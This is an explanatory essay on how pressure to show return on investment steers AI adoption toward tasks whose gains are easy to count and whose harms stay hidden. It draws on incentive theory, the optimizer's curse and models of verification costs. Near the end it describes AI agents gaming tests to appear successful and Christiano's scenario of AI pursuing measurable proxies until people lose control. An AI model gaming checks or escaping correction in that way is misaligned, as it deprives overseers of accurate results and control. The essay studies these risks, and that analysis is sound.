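# How pressure to quantify benefits steers AI adoption toward tasks with invisible harms

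## How do organisations decide whether an AI deployment has paid off?

Return on investment (ROI) is a ratio that businesses and public bodies use to judge whether a purchase was worth its price. Managers applied it to machinery and advertising long before they applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) deployments, meaning any AI tool that an organisation pays for and uses in ordinary work. Examples include chatbots that draft emails, systems that answer customers' questions, and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that write software. The people who approve budgets increasingly want each deployment to show a return. This is reasonable, but it may lead managers to favour uses of AI whose gains are easy to count, including uses whose harms are hard to see.

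### The usual calculation

The formula is short:

ROI = (measured benefits − measured costs) ÷ measured costs

A benefit or a cost that nobody measures has no place in it.

Suppose a firm buys an AI writing assistant for 100 office staff at $30 each a month, or $36,000 a year. In a questionnaire, the staff estimate that the tool saves each of them 12 minutes a day. Over 220 working days that comes to 44 hours a person, or 4,400 hours in total, which the finance department values at $176,000, based on a wage of $40 an hour. The return on investment (ROI) is the estimated gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. Here that is (176,000 − 36,000) ÷ 36,000, which the firm would report as about 390%.

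The 12 minutes is a guess by the people who use the tool. Multiplying it by the wage assumes that staff turn each saved minute into work worth a minute's pay. If they spend it on longer breaks or unnecessary tasks, the $176,000 will not show up in the accounts. The firm also counted only licences as a cost, leaving out training, the IT department's time, and the time staff spend checking and correcting the tool's output, which is part of the oversight cost.

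The licence also needs to save very little time to pay for itself, about two and a half minutes per person per day at these prices. Few people can recall how long their emails used to take that precisely. Some firms have records rather than guesses, but they often only compare the same number before and after the tool arrived. Without a comparison group of similar staff who didn't have the tool, they cannot easily separate its effect from everything else that changed.

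### Where the numbers come from

Five kinds of number turn up again and again in these calculations.

| Number | Where an organisation gets it | How it becomes money |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Staff questionnaires, sometimes timesheets or system logs | Hours multiplied by a wage rate |
| Tickets closed (a ticket is one logged request from a customer or colleague) | Help-desk or customer-service software | Tickets multiplied by the usual cost of handling one |
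| Revenue | Sales and billing records | Already money, though someone must decide how much of it to credit to the AI |
| Headcount | Payroll | Posts cut or left empty, multiplied by salary |
| Usage | The supplier's dashboard of log-ins, clicks and active users | It doesn't, directly; usage shows only that people open the tool |

Government departments use much the same measures, but most of them sell nothing, so they rely more on staff time, cases processed and number of posts.

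Time saved seems to be the most common measure of whether AI has paid off, probably because almost any use of a chatbot saves some time and a questionnaire can measure it cheaply. In *The hidden ROI of AI*, Ammanath and Rowan (2026) give a typical example from their own firm, the consultancy Deloitte, where employees reported saving two hours a week with an in-house AI tool. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, based on nationally representative surveys of American adults, put the saving at 2.1% of all work hours in August 2026. Only 40.5% of workers used generative AI for work, so each user saved roughly two hours in a forty-hour week on average. The agreement with Deloitte's figure is mildly reassuring, though both figures are self-reported.

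Companies rarely report financial results from AI projects. Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*, cited a count by the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute of nearly 17,000 AI projects at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Companies reported a financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue, for 3% of the projects. Among the 479 projects that named the AI company Anthropic or its model Claude, the share was about 2.5%, and most of the benefit that companies did report was time saved. A project with no reported financial result may still have had one.

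One of the exceptions in Stoller's article is the pizza chain Domino's. According to Brainbase Labs, the company that runs its AI agents, Domino's pays $20 to $30 a week for the agents to track competitors' prices and promotions, where it used to pay an outside consulting team thousands of dollars a month. Domino's could put a figure on the saving because the agents replaced a service it was already being billed for. The saving is a good example of a countable gain, meaning a benefit that existing records already capture.

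### Who asks for the proof

In a company, the request to show that an AI deployment has paid off usually comes from the board, which answers to shareholders, and from the chief financial officer, who has to approve the licence renewal. In government it comes from the treasury or finance ministry, which divides money among departments and wants savings it can take out of next year's budget.

In April and May 2026, 24% of the business leaders surveyed by the accountancy firm KPMG felt pressure to prove AI's value to investors, while only 7% could report an established ROI (Consulting.us, *As AI usage matures, leaders facing pressure to show ROI*). *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value* (Condon, 2026) reports Deloitte's finding that many American health systems have no mature way of attributing financial results to their AI spending.

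*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) gives the most cited figure for how many organisations formally measure the ROI of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). In its survey of 801 senior decision-makers at American companies with at least 1,000 employees, conducted in June and July 2025, 72% said their organisation did so. The survey did not include this question before 2025, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *GenAI in the Enterprise*, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

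The people behind this survey include academic experts and also people who do better business if companies believe that AI pays and want help with it. Wharton Human-AI Research, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, sponsored the survey, and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy, did the research and analysis. Stefano Puntoni is a marketing professor at the school. Jeremy Korst was a partner at GBK Collective and founded Mindspan Labs, an AI consultancy that he still headed when Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) came out.

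KPMG's own survey is much less flattering. *AI is not exempt from the laws of cost-benefit analysis* (Fisher, 2026) reports that among 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries, 89% claimed value from AI but only 12% said they consistently assessed that value against its cost across the organisation. Fisher is KPMG International's head of advisory, and his firm sells AI advice. Its commercial interest runs somewhat opposite to GBK's, because it gains if companies have lost track of their AI bills and need help. Fisher adds that leaders with an established ROI are four times as likely to track costs consistently, and KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) puts established returns at 15% among leaders with a clear view of their AI costs, against 3% among the rest. Tracking costs may produce returns, but it could just as well be that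 a company has to track its costs before it can report an ROI at all.

The 72% and 12% figures are probably both right, because the samples differ in year and country, and the questions differ more. An organisation that tracks how many documents its staff process with AI could truthfully say both that it measures returns and that it doesn't consistently compare them with what it spends. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) lists "better decision-making" as one component of meaningful business value, alongside productivity gains, cost savings and revenue growth, and a company could claim better decision-making without producing a figure. Much of what organisations call ROI measurement may therefore cover only benefits, with costs missing or incomplete.

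Korst and Puntoni also asked how organisations measure returns, offering nine methods to choose from. The most common were tracking staff engagement or productivity through measures such as clicks and hours of use (47%) and tracking profits or losses specific to AI (46%). Changes in staff performance after training and gains in throughput, the amount of work that gets done, were each used by 42%. The average organisation used between three and four of the nine. None of the nine covers mistakes, rework or time spent checking. This partly reflects the questionnaire, because a company that logs AI errors carefully had no way to report this. But the list was meant to cover usual practice, and the leaders who answered did know about the problem, since they named inaccurate data among the main barriers to using AI.

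In the same survey, 74% said that their ROI was positive, but the question asked them to answer from "internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", so their answers were closer to opinion than to accounts. Answers also differed by rank, with 45% of vice-presidents and above calling the return significantly positive, against 27% of managers and directors. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) found that by the following year 80% of leaders reported a positive return and 28% a strongly positive one.

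Surveys that ask about whole firms find smaller effects. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. These economists work at universities and central banks and don't sell AI advice. Their result doesn't outright contradict the more positive findings, since a small project can repay its cost many times over without noticeably changing a large company's totals. But it does suggest that much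 of the time counted as saved in calculations like the one above never becomes measurable output.

### Costs that stay out of the sum

Costs that arrive as bills are easy to put into the formula, but some equally real costs are never billed. TechTarget's *8 AI costs leaders don't always budget for but should* contrasts licences, cloud services and integration work, which appear in invoices and financial plans, with costs such as staff turnover or damage to a company's reputation. It quotes Nick Misner, an executive at the training company Cybrary, who calls human review of AI output "a recurring operating cost almost nobody budgets for". Misner's company sells training, but his description does fit review time, which is absorbed into the ordinary working day.

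A hidden cost is a real cost that is missing from the measured return, and it can go missing in three ways.

The harm from an AI deployment may be spread too thin for anyone to notice. Suppose an AI tool writes a muddled summary of a meeting and sends it to 40 people, each of whom spends three minutes working out what the meeting decided. The person who no longer has to write the summary reports saving 20 minutes, but no timesheet records the two hours of paid time the recipients lost.

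The harm from an AI error may appear only after an organisation has calculated its return. For example, an assistant might draft a contract with the wrong renewal date, and two years later the contract renews itself at a price the firm had meant to renegotiate. Until somebody finds it, the wrong date is a latent error, a mistake made but not yet discovered, and an ROI calculation at the end of the first year will count the contract as a success. A first-year calculation can also miss slower changes. TechTarget describes model drift, in which an AI system's output gradually becomes less accurate as the world moves away from the data behind it, with no obvious moment of failure. In Korst and Puntoni's survey, 43% of leaders saw a risk that their staff's skills would decline, another cost that no first-year budget would show.

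The harm from an AI deployment may fall on someone outside the organisation. For example, a phone company's chatbot might misunderstand a question about a bill and end the chat, leaving the customer to spend half an hour finding another way to get help. The company's records would show one ticket closed at a low cost, but not her half hour, because the company doesn't pay for it. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

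The three overlap. For instance, a latent error in a medical record may come to light years later and harm a patient who had no say in buying the software.

Benefits go missing in the same ways. Fisher's example is fraud prevention, where the gain is a loss that never happened and so never appeared in the accounts. Half of the respondents in the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said that AI helped them make better decisions, a benefit that also goes unrecorded. For some uses, leaving things out of the formula will therefore make AI look worse than it is.

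### Two links

The worry about demanding a return on every AI deployment depends on two separate claims, and it is easy to argue for one and assume the other.

One claim is that when organisations insist on a return, money and staff go to uses whose gains show up in existing records, ahead of uses that might do as much good without leaving a record. The surveys above show that formal measurement is common, at least among large American firms, but a firm can measure its returns diligently and still choose its projects because a competitor did something similar or because the chief executive saw an impressive demonstration. To test the claim, researchers have to look at which uses organisations take up and fund, and whether they choose them because the gains are easy to count.

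The other claim is that the uses chosen in this way carry more hidden harm than the uses organisations passed over. Finding some hidden harm in the chosen uses isn't enough, since every use has some. The claim could easily be false. Sorting help-desk requests is easy to count because it is routine, and mistakes may surface fastest in routine work, as when a printer still doesn't work and somebody complains within the hour. Strategic advice to a board is hard to count, and bad AI advice there might do great damage without anybody tracing it back. But help-desk software logs a closed ticket whether or not anyone solved the problem, so a deployment that handles tickets badly can show the same gain as one that handles them well.

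The worry that demands for ROI spread hidden harm is justified only if countable gains attract adoption and the uses that produce them hide more harm than the alternatives. Each claim needs its own evidence. If only the first is true, organisations that insist on ROI lose little beyond some missed opportunities. If only the second is true, the harm is real, but organisations choose those uses for other reasons and the demand for proof isn't what spreads it.

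## Why would counting only some results change what gets done?

People worried about counting only part of a job long before AI. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, by the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995, first published in 1975), describes a division of an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. Managers judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because policyholders who received too little complained, while those who received too much usually kept quiet. The managers' count therefore missed most overpayments.

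Kerr puts much of the blame on managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards, which he thinks may work in the predictable parts of an organisation but tend to go wrong elsewhere. He also argues that firms seldom check whether a new management programme was worth its price because the department that would do the checking is often the one that introduced it, and would rather collect favourable anecdotes. A department that pushed for an AI tool and then reports on its return is in much the same position.

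Kerr's own evidence is mostly anecdotal too. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 for finding someone incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr has no comparison group, such as a county that paid the same fee either way, so these figures don't show that the higher fee influenced the findings. Perhaps people only start such cases when the answer is fairly obvious.

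### Two tasks, one of them measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the mathematics of the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their main example was the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills in the tests instead.

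A simplified version of their model has one worker and two tasks. The employer measures and rewards task 1, and nobody measures task 2. Write t1 and t2 for the effort the worker puts into each. A unit of effort on task 1 earns a reward β. A unit of effort on task 2 earns nothing, but the worker cares about doing it properly and gets satisfaction worth b from it. Effort is also tiring, and its cost to the worker is:

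cost = ½(t1² + t2²) + γ·t1·t2

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort on a task more tiring than the last. The number γ (between 0 and 1 here) describes how strongly the tasks compete. When γ is above zero, effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, as when both use the same few hours of concentration.

The worker adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

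β = t1 + γ·t2

b = t2 + γ·t1

Solving them gives:

t1 = (β − γb) ÷ (1 − γ²)

t2 = (b − γβ) ÷ (1 − γ²)

The reward β has a minus sign in the formula for t2, so if the employer pays more for task 1, the worker does less of task 2, even though task 2 is no harder and the worker cares about it as much as before. This is the multitask problem. With γ = 0.5 and b = 1, the worker's effort is as follows.

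| Reward for task 1 (β) | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the employer doubles the reward from 1 to 2, it records three times as much effort on task 1. But total effort has risen by only half, because nobody is doing task 2 any more. The employer has gained 1.33 units of task 1 and lost 0.67 units of task 2. If a unit of task 2 is worth more than twice a unit of task 1, the employer is worse off even before it pays the larger reward.

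This depends on the tasks competing. If γ is zero, rewarding task 1 has no effect on task 2. If γ is negative, the tasks help each other, and Holmström and Milgrom point out that this makes rewarding the measured one more attractive. In an office that uses AI, it seems possible for tasks to compete or to help each other. Producing more drafts with a chatbot leaves less time to check them, but someone who learns the tool well enough to work faster may also get better at spotting its mistakes.

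### Weaker rewards and separate jobs

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that it is sometimes best not to reward the measured task at all. They consider a homeowner who could pay a builder extra for finishing on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder can shift attention freely between tasks and that a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would then draw all the builder's attention to punctuality, so the homeowner does best with a fixed fee. The result also assumes that people are willing to do some work without extra pay, since otherwise the fixed fee would buy nothing.

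More generally, they found that an employer should reward an activity less strongly when the other activities competing for the worker's time are harder to measure. An organisation that does not know how many mistakes its AI tools cause would therefore do better to put less pressure on staff to show minutes saved.

Their other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure tasks to someone else, with weak ones. A firm might have one team process documents with AI and a separate team on fixed salaries check a sample of the results. Holmström and Milgrom admit that some work can't be split this way, because a worker paid by the piece can always hurry. In the slides for his 2016 Nobel lecture, Holmström listed some well-known failures under the heading "you get what you pay for". They included fake performance at the bank Wells Fargo and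 the case of the oil company BP, which he thought had rewarded output at the expense of safety before its spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Measures that are right on average

Even when there is only one task, a reward can go wrong if the measure doesn't match the goal. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that contracts that pay people for something other than what the employer wants generally give the wrong incentives, even when the employee doesn't mind risk. He also showed that how much such contracts achieve depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective.

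Employees usually know more about each case than their employer does. Suppose a firm pays help-desk staff for each closed ticket because a closed ticket is worth $10 to it on average. One customer's problem can be solved with a single line of advice, which is worth $20 to the firm. Another customer will go away after a single line that solves nothing, which is worth $0. The measure is right on average, but the employee earns the same for both tickets and has no financial reason to spend an hour on a third customer whose problem would be worth $100 to solve.

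Some people go further and game the measure, raising the number without producing any of the result it was meant to represent. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils the answers to statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own rating. Such cases fall under Goodhart's law, which is usually stated today as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. Test scores go up mainly because pupils learn more, until a teacher's pay depends on the scores and she has a reason to find other ways of raising them. A quota for using an AI tool would be easy to game, since staff can open the tool without doing anything useful with it.

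Recent theory suggests that firms can respond through whom they hire. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a fixed budget between two goals, one well measured and one badly measured. The manager has information about the likely results that the firm lacks. The firm can't split the job because it is a single decision about where the money goes. Holmström and Milgrom would expect the firm to reward both goals weakly. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that it can do better by appointing someone who cares more about the badly measured goal than the firm does, and then strongly rewarding the well-measured one. The manager's own preferences keep the badly measured goal from being neglected.

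A firm worried about hidden errors could therefore put a manager who cares a great deal about quality in charge of its AI budget and still ask for a strong return. This result comes from a mathematical model in which the firm cares about both quality and returns from the start. If the harm from an AI deployment falls on people outside the firm, the firm may have no reason to look for such a manager.

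### What happened in factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested the multitask problem between 2009 and 2012 in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. They followed 126 workers doing simple jobs such as packing clocks. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't trace defects back to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret. Each worker spent some hours with a bonus of about 40% of base pay for output above an hourly target, and some hours with only a letter of encouragement.

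With the bonus, workers produced 16.2% more per hour than with the letter alone, and their defect rate rose by 72.4% from a low base. The researchers estimated the rise in defects by comparing each worker with herself. The plain averages differ less, at 1.2% of possible defects with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, and that gap could well be chance. Output was still higher after subtracting the defective work, so the bonus raised production. But the factories' own inspections would probably not have revealed what happened to quality.

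The effect was almost entirely among workers on a flat hourly wage, who produced 29.0% more with the bonus and whose defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers already paid by the piece produced only 3.7% more, with no clear change in defects. In the 2018 published version, Hong and colleagues again found a statistically significant trade-off only for the flat-wage group. They suspect that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limits. If offices are similar, a new demand for measurable results would displace careful work most among salaried staff whose output nobody had counted before.

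Most earlier studies found smaller effects or none. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman that rewarded teachers for their pupils' results. The pupils did better on what the scheme rewarded and no worse on what it left out. This is reassuring about the example Holmström and Milgrom started from. Hong and colleagues also cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor of an economics journal that paid its referees (the experts who assess submitted papers) for meeting a deadline. The referees sent their reports sooner, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before. Their anonymous comments to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

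Hong and colleagues think visibility explains much of the difference. In most of the earlier studies, the employer could see the unrewarded work even though it didn't pay for it, and people may be reluctant to neglect work when someone could notice. This is plausible, though the studies differ in many other ways. If so, latent errors in AI output would be the main worry, since nobody sees them at the time.

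### When passable work gets cheaper

AI may also change how much a firm has to pay to get careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI reduces the effort needed for satisfactory work more than the effort needed for careful work. In their model the firm can't observe effort, so it has to pay enough for good results to make care worthwhile for workers.

Suppose a good report is worth $50 to a firm and a bad one is worth nothing. A careful worker always produces a good report, and a hasty worker does so 80% of the time. The worker's effort costs the equivalent of $10 for careful work and $6 for hasty work. If the firm pays a wage w only for good reports, the worker will take care when w − 10 is at least 0.8w − 6, so the firm has to pay $20 and keeps $30. The firm could instead accept hasty work for a flat wage. If the worker could get a job elsewhere that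 leaves $5 after the cost of effort, that wage would be $11. A hasty report is worth $40 on average, so the firm would keep $29, slightly less than if it paid for care.

Now an AI tool cuts the cost of care to $9 and the cost of haste to $3. Careful work is easier, but the wage needed to get it rises to $30 because haste is now much more tempting. The firm would keep $20 if it paid for careful work and $32 if it accepted hasty work for $8, so it switches to hasty work. The firm gains $2 and the worker loses $5, so together they are worse off than before the tool arrived. In other versions of the model, the firm loses as well.

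Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on studies from 2023 to 2025 of work such as writing and customer support. If newer tools ease careful work as much as passable work, the effect disappears. On the other hand, the firm in their model knows about every bad report. A real firm that misses some would find hasty work even more attractive.

### Picking the highest number

The explanations so far depend on someone responding to a reward, but an organisation that chooses between projects by their estimated returns can choose the wrong ones even if nobody's behaviour changes.

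The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. A firm might compare three projects that are all truly worth nothing. Its estimate for each contains a random error but is right on average. The firm picks the project with the highest estimate, which is likely to be one whose estimate came out too high. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of $100,000, the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by an average of $85,000. With ten such projects, the average shortfall is $154,000.

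*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, on average, the project a firm picks does no better than the firm estimated. The picked project has an estimate at least as high as that of the project that is really best, and a true value no higher. So the firm overestimates its pick by at least as much as it overestimates the best project. Since it overestimates the best project by zero on average, it overestimates its pick by zero or more on average.

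The optimizer's curse weakens when the projects differ in value. If the true values of three projects are one standard deviation apart, the firm picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error. The curse also weakens when the estimates share the same error. A firm that values every saved hour at the same inflated wage will overstate the return on all its AI tools, but this is less likely to make it choose a bad one.

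What ROI calculations leave out isn't random in this way, but it can mislead a firm similarly:

measured return = true return + hidden cost − hidden benefit

Suppose a firm can afford one of three AI projects, with returns in thousands of dollars.

| Project | Measured return | Hidden cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The firm picks C and gets 30, when either of the other projects would have returned 80. Nobody has gamed the measurements, and they may all be accurate. Under the same rule, the firm would also reject a fourth project with a measured return of 60 and a hidden benefit of 70, even though its total return of 130 would be the highest of the four.

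Choosing by measured return fails in this example because C has the largest hidden cost. If A and C swapped hidden costs, C would be worth 120 and choosing by measured return would be right. There are two reasons to expect the project with the highest measured return to have a large hidden cost. First, the projects on a shortlist may be about equally good, in which case the differences in measured return come mostly from what the firm failed to measure. Second, a single decision can raise the measured return and the hidden cost together, as when a team stops checking AI drafts, saves hours and lets more mistakes through. If neither is the case, choosing the project with the highest measured return is sensible.

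Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the firm would have expected beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that its author published a similar method a year after theirs. Suppose that past AI projects were worth 60 on average, and the firm gives that average and each new estimate about equal weight. It would mark the three projects down from 80, 100 and 120 to 70, 80 and 90. The firm would be less disappointed, but it would still pick C.

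To choose differently, the firm would have to know that projects like C usually have larger hidden costs than projects like A or B. If similar projects had turned out to cost 60 more than anyone measured, the firm could mark C down to 60 and choose B. Ben-Haim objects that this method requires prior probabilities, which the firm has to get from somewhere. This is especially awkward for hidden costs, because the firm would need a record of costs it never measured.

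## When does unchecked AI work look profitable?

A firm can have accurate figures and sensible rewards and still find it unprofitable to check its AI's work. This happens when a check costs more than the firm's own share of the damage it would prevent. The working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a whole economy around this problem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The core of the paper compares two costs with two limits.

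### Four zones

In the model, a firm automates a task when AI can do it for less than the firm would pay a person. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, so firms keep automating more tasks.

A task is checkable when the cost to verify the result is below the most that the firm would pay for a check. Catalini and colleagues write the cost to verify as:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

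Feedback time is how long it takes for results to show whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to run and years for an investment in a start-up. Experienced people can judge the work sooner, but they also cost more. If an expert checks twice as fast as a colleague and earns three times as much, the expert's check costs one and a half times as much. Experts are also expected to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work that trains them.

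The two comparisons produce four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than the wage | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI costs more than the wage | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A short piece of code would usually fall in the safe industrial zone. Catalini and colleagues consider corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital too expensive to audit because the results take years to appear. If AI can also do this work cheaply, the work falls in the runaway risk zone, where an AI can do well on quarterly figures long before anyone learns whether its advice was good.

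The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. AI is cheaper than people at 60 of them, people can afford to check 50, and 35 are in both groups. The gap is 10 tasks, but the runaway risk zone, which covers tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can't afford to check, contains 25. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 15 artisan tasks, which people can afford to check but AI can't do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues point this out and treat the runaway risk zone as the real source of danger. If AI became cheaper than people at all 100 tasks and people could still afford to check only 50, both numbers would be 50.

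They call the harm that escapes from this zone the "Trojan Horse" externality:

externality = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI work

Alignment here is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the AI's work matches what people wanted. Suppose it is 0.9 and AI produces 1,000 units of work, spread evenly across 60 tasks. If people verify the 35 tasks they can check, about 42 units will look finished without doing what anybody wanted, and a firm that measures output will count all 1,000. With perfect alignment the externality would be zero, so a task in the runaway risk zone isn't necessarily harmful.

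### One contract at three prices

Suppose a firm draws up contracts for its clients. Each contract costs $50 if a staff member writes it and $1 if an AI does. Of the AI's contracts, 4% contain a mistake that eventually causes a $2,000 loss, of which the firm bears a quarter and the client the rest. A person can catch every such mistake for $30 a contract. For simplicity, assume that staff make no mistakes and that correcting the AI's mistakes costs nothing extra.

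The average loss from an unchecked contract is 4% of $2,000, or $80, of which the firm bears $20.

| | Firm pays | Client loses | Society pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unchecked | $21 | $60 | $81 |
| AI, checked | $31 | $0 | $31 |
| Human | $50 | $0 | $50 |

Skipping the check saves the firm $10 a contract and costs its clients $60. The firm would pay at most $20 for a check, so the contracts fall in the runaway risk zone. If it bore the whole loss, it would pay up to $80, and the same contracts would fall in the safe industrial zone.

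A return on investment calculation would make skipping the check look even better. Compared with paying $50 for a human contract, the checked AI returns (50 − 31) ÷ 31, or 61%, and the unchecked AI returns 138%. If the firm does the calculation before any contract has gone wrong, it will see a cost of $1 and a return of 4,900%.

The ranking changes as the firm's share of the loss rises.

| Firm's share of the loss | Cost to the firm of unchecked AI | Cheapest to dearest for the firm |
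|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 | Unchecked, checked, human |
| 25% | $21 | Unchecked, checked, human |
| 50% | $41 | Checked, unchecked, human |
| 75% | $61 | Checked, human, unchecked |
| 100% | $81 | Checked, human, unchecked |

Checking the AI's work becomes the cheapest option once the firm's share passes 37.5%, and above about 61% even using a human is cheaper than unchecked AI. Catalini and colleagues similarly show with algebra that a firm's spending on checks shrinks towards the minimum as its liability for unchecked failures falls to zero.

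But the firm can only respond to losses it expects to notice. If it were liable for every dollar of loss but traced only one mistake in three to the AI, it would estimate the cost of unchecked work at about $28 and still skip the check.

The ranking may have changed in practice for American lawyers. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), they now check AI-written briefs before filing because skipping the check would cost them more. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases made up by AI, and a bad brief can also lead to a malpractice claim. The sanctions show that some lawyers didn't check, and it is hard to know how many do now. Still, the conditions for checking are unusually favourable, since opposing lawyers can look up a citation and the penalty falls on the person who skipped the check.

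The firm and its clients sometimes agree about whether to check contracts. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives a rule for when readers should verify AI-written work, and it also applies here. Checking is better than trusting when the error rate is higher than the cost of a check divided by the damage from an error. That threshold is 30 ÷ 500, or 6%, for the firm and 30 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5%, for society. If the AI got 10% of contracts wrong, the firm would pay for checks out of self-interest, and if it got 1% wrong, checks would cost everyone more than they saved. The danger comes from a fairly good AI, because the firm's interests conflict with society's only when the error rate is between 1.5% and 6%.

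Often the employee decides whether to check the AI's work, and the firm never finds out. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In the model, a rational worker switches abruptly between these options, and a better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer.

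Suppose checking one of these contracts takes effort that an employee values at $30, and the employee expects a harmful mistake to bring $800 worth of trouble. At an error rate of 4%, the expected trouble is $32, so the employee checks every contract. If the supplier improves the AI and the error rate falls to 3.5%, the expected trouble is $28 and the employee stops checking. The improvement therefore raises the average loss from mistakes from nothing to $70 a contract.

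### Why machine learning may favour what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason to worry about work that is hard to judge. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies, but trial and error suits goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't learn this way, because nothing shows soon afterwards whether the help was good.

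Christiano therefore expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and the goals people care about. For example, he contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and making someone feel less uncertain with giving them more knowledge. He thought people would at first notice when a measure had gone wrong and improve it, but that the systems would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning to correct. There might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

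In the multitask problem, workers neglect unmeasured work because their time and energy are limited. Christiano's argument would hold without that limit. Even if AI made progress on both measurable and hard-to-measure goals, it would make faster progress on the measurable ones, and institutions that already favour those goals would favour them more.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo failures such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. He thought that if they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had written that he thought people would more likely than not align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that his post described what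 might happen if they failed.

Shulman was writing about society as a whole, and his reply seems weaker for a single firm. Even if the firm with the contracts owned an excellent AI, it would use it to protect its clients only if the extra checking cost less than the $20 a contract that mistakes cost the firm itself. Whether the reply works for ordinary organisations therefore depends largely on how cheap good checking becomes.

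### Does the model fit the world?

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the cost of automating or verifying any actual task. They take wages and verification budgets as given, and they only sketch their extensions, including those on AI checkers and firms deploying too much AI. The model explains how unchecked work can be profitable, but it can't show how often it is.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms always check too little when they bear only part of the harm, but a rival model is less conclusive. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to appearing successful, such as by passing a test without solving the problem. Firms can pay for checks that discourage this. If all firms check more, the agents do more useful work, firms compete harder for staff and wages rise, so each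 firm gains less than it expected. Firms may therefore spend too much on checking, unless the extra checks do enough to prevent a disaster that would hit everyone.

Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that moving a little money from AI capacity to checking makes people better off. But his model has no clients who bear the cost of a particular firm's mistakes, and the problem in the contract example arises because clients do.

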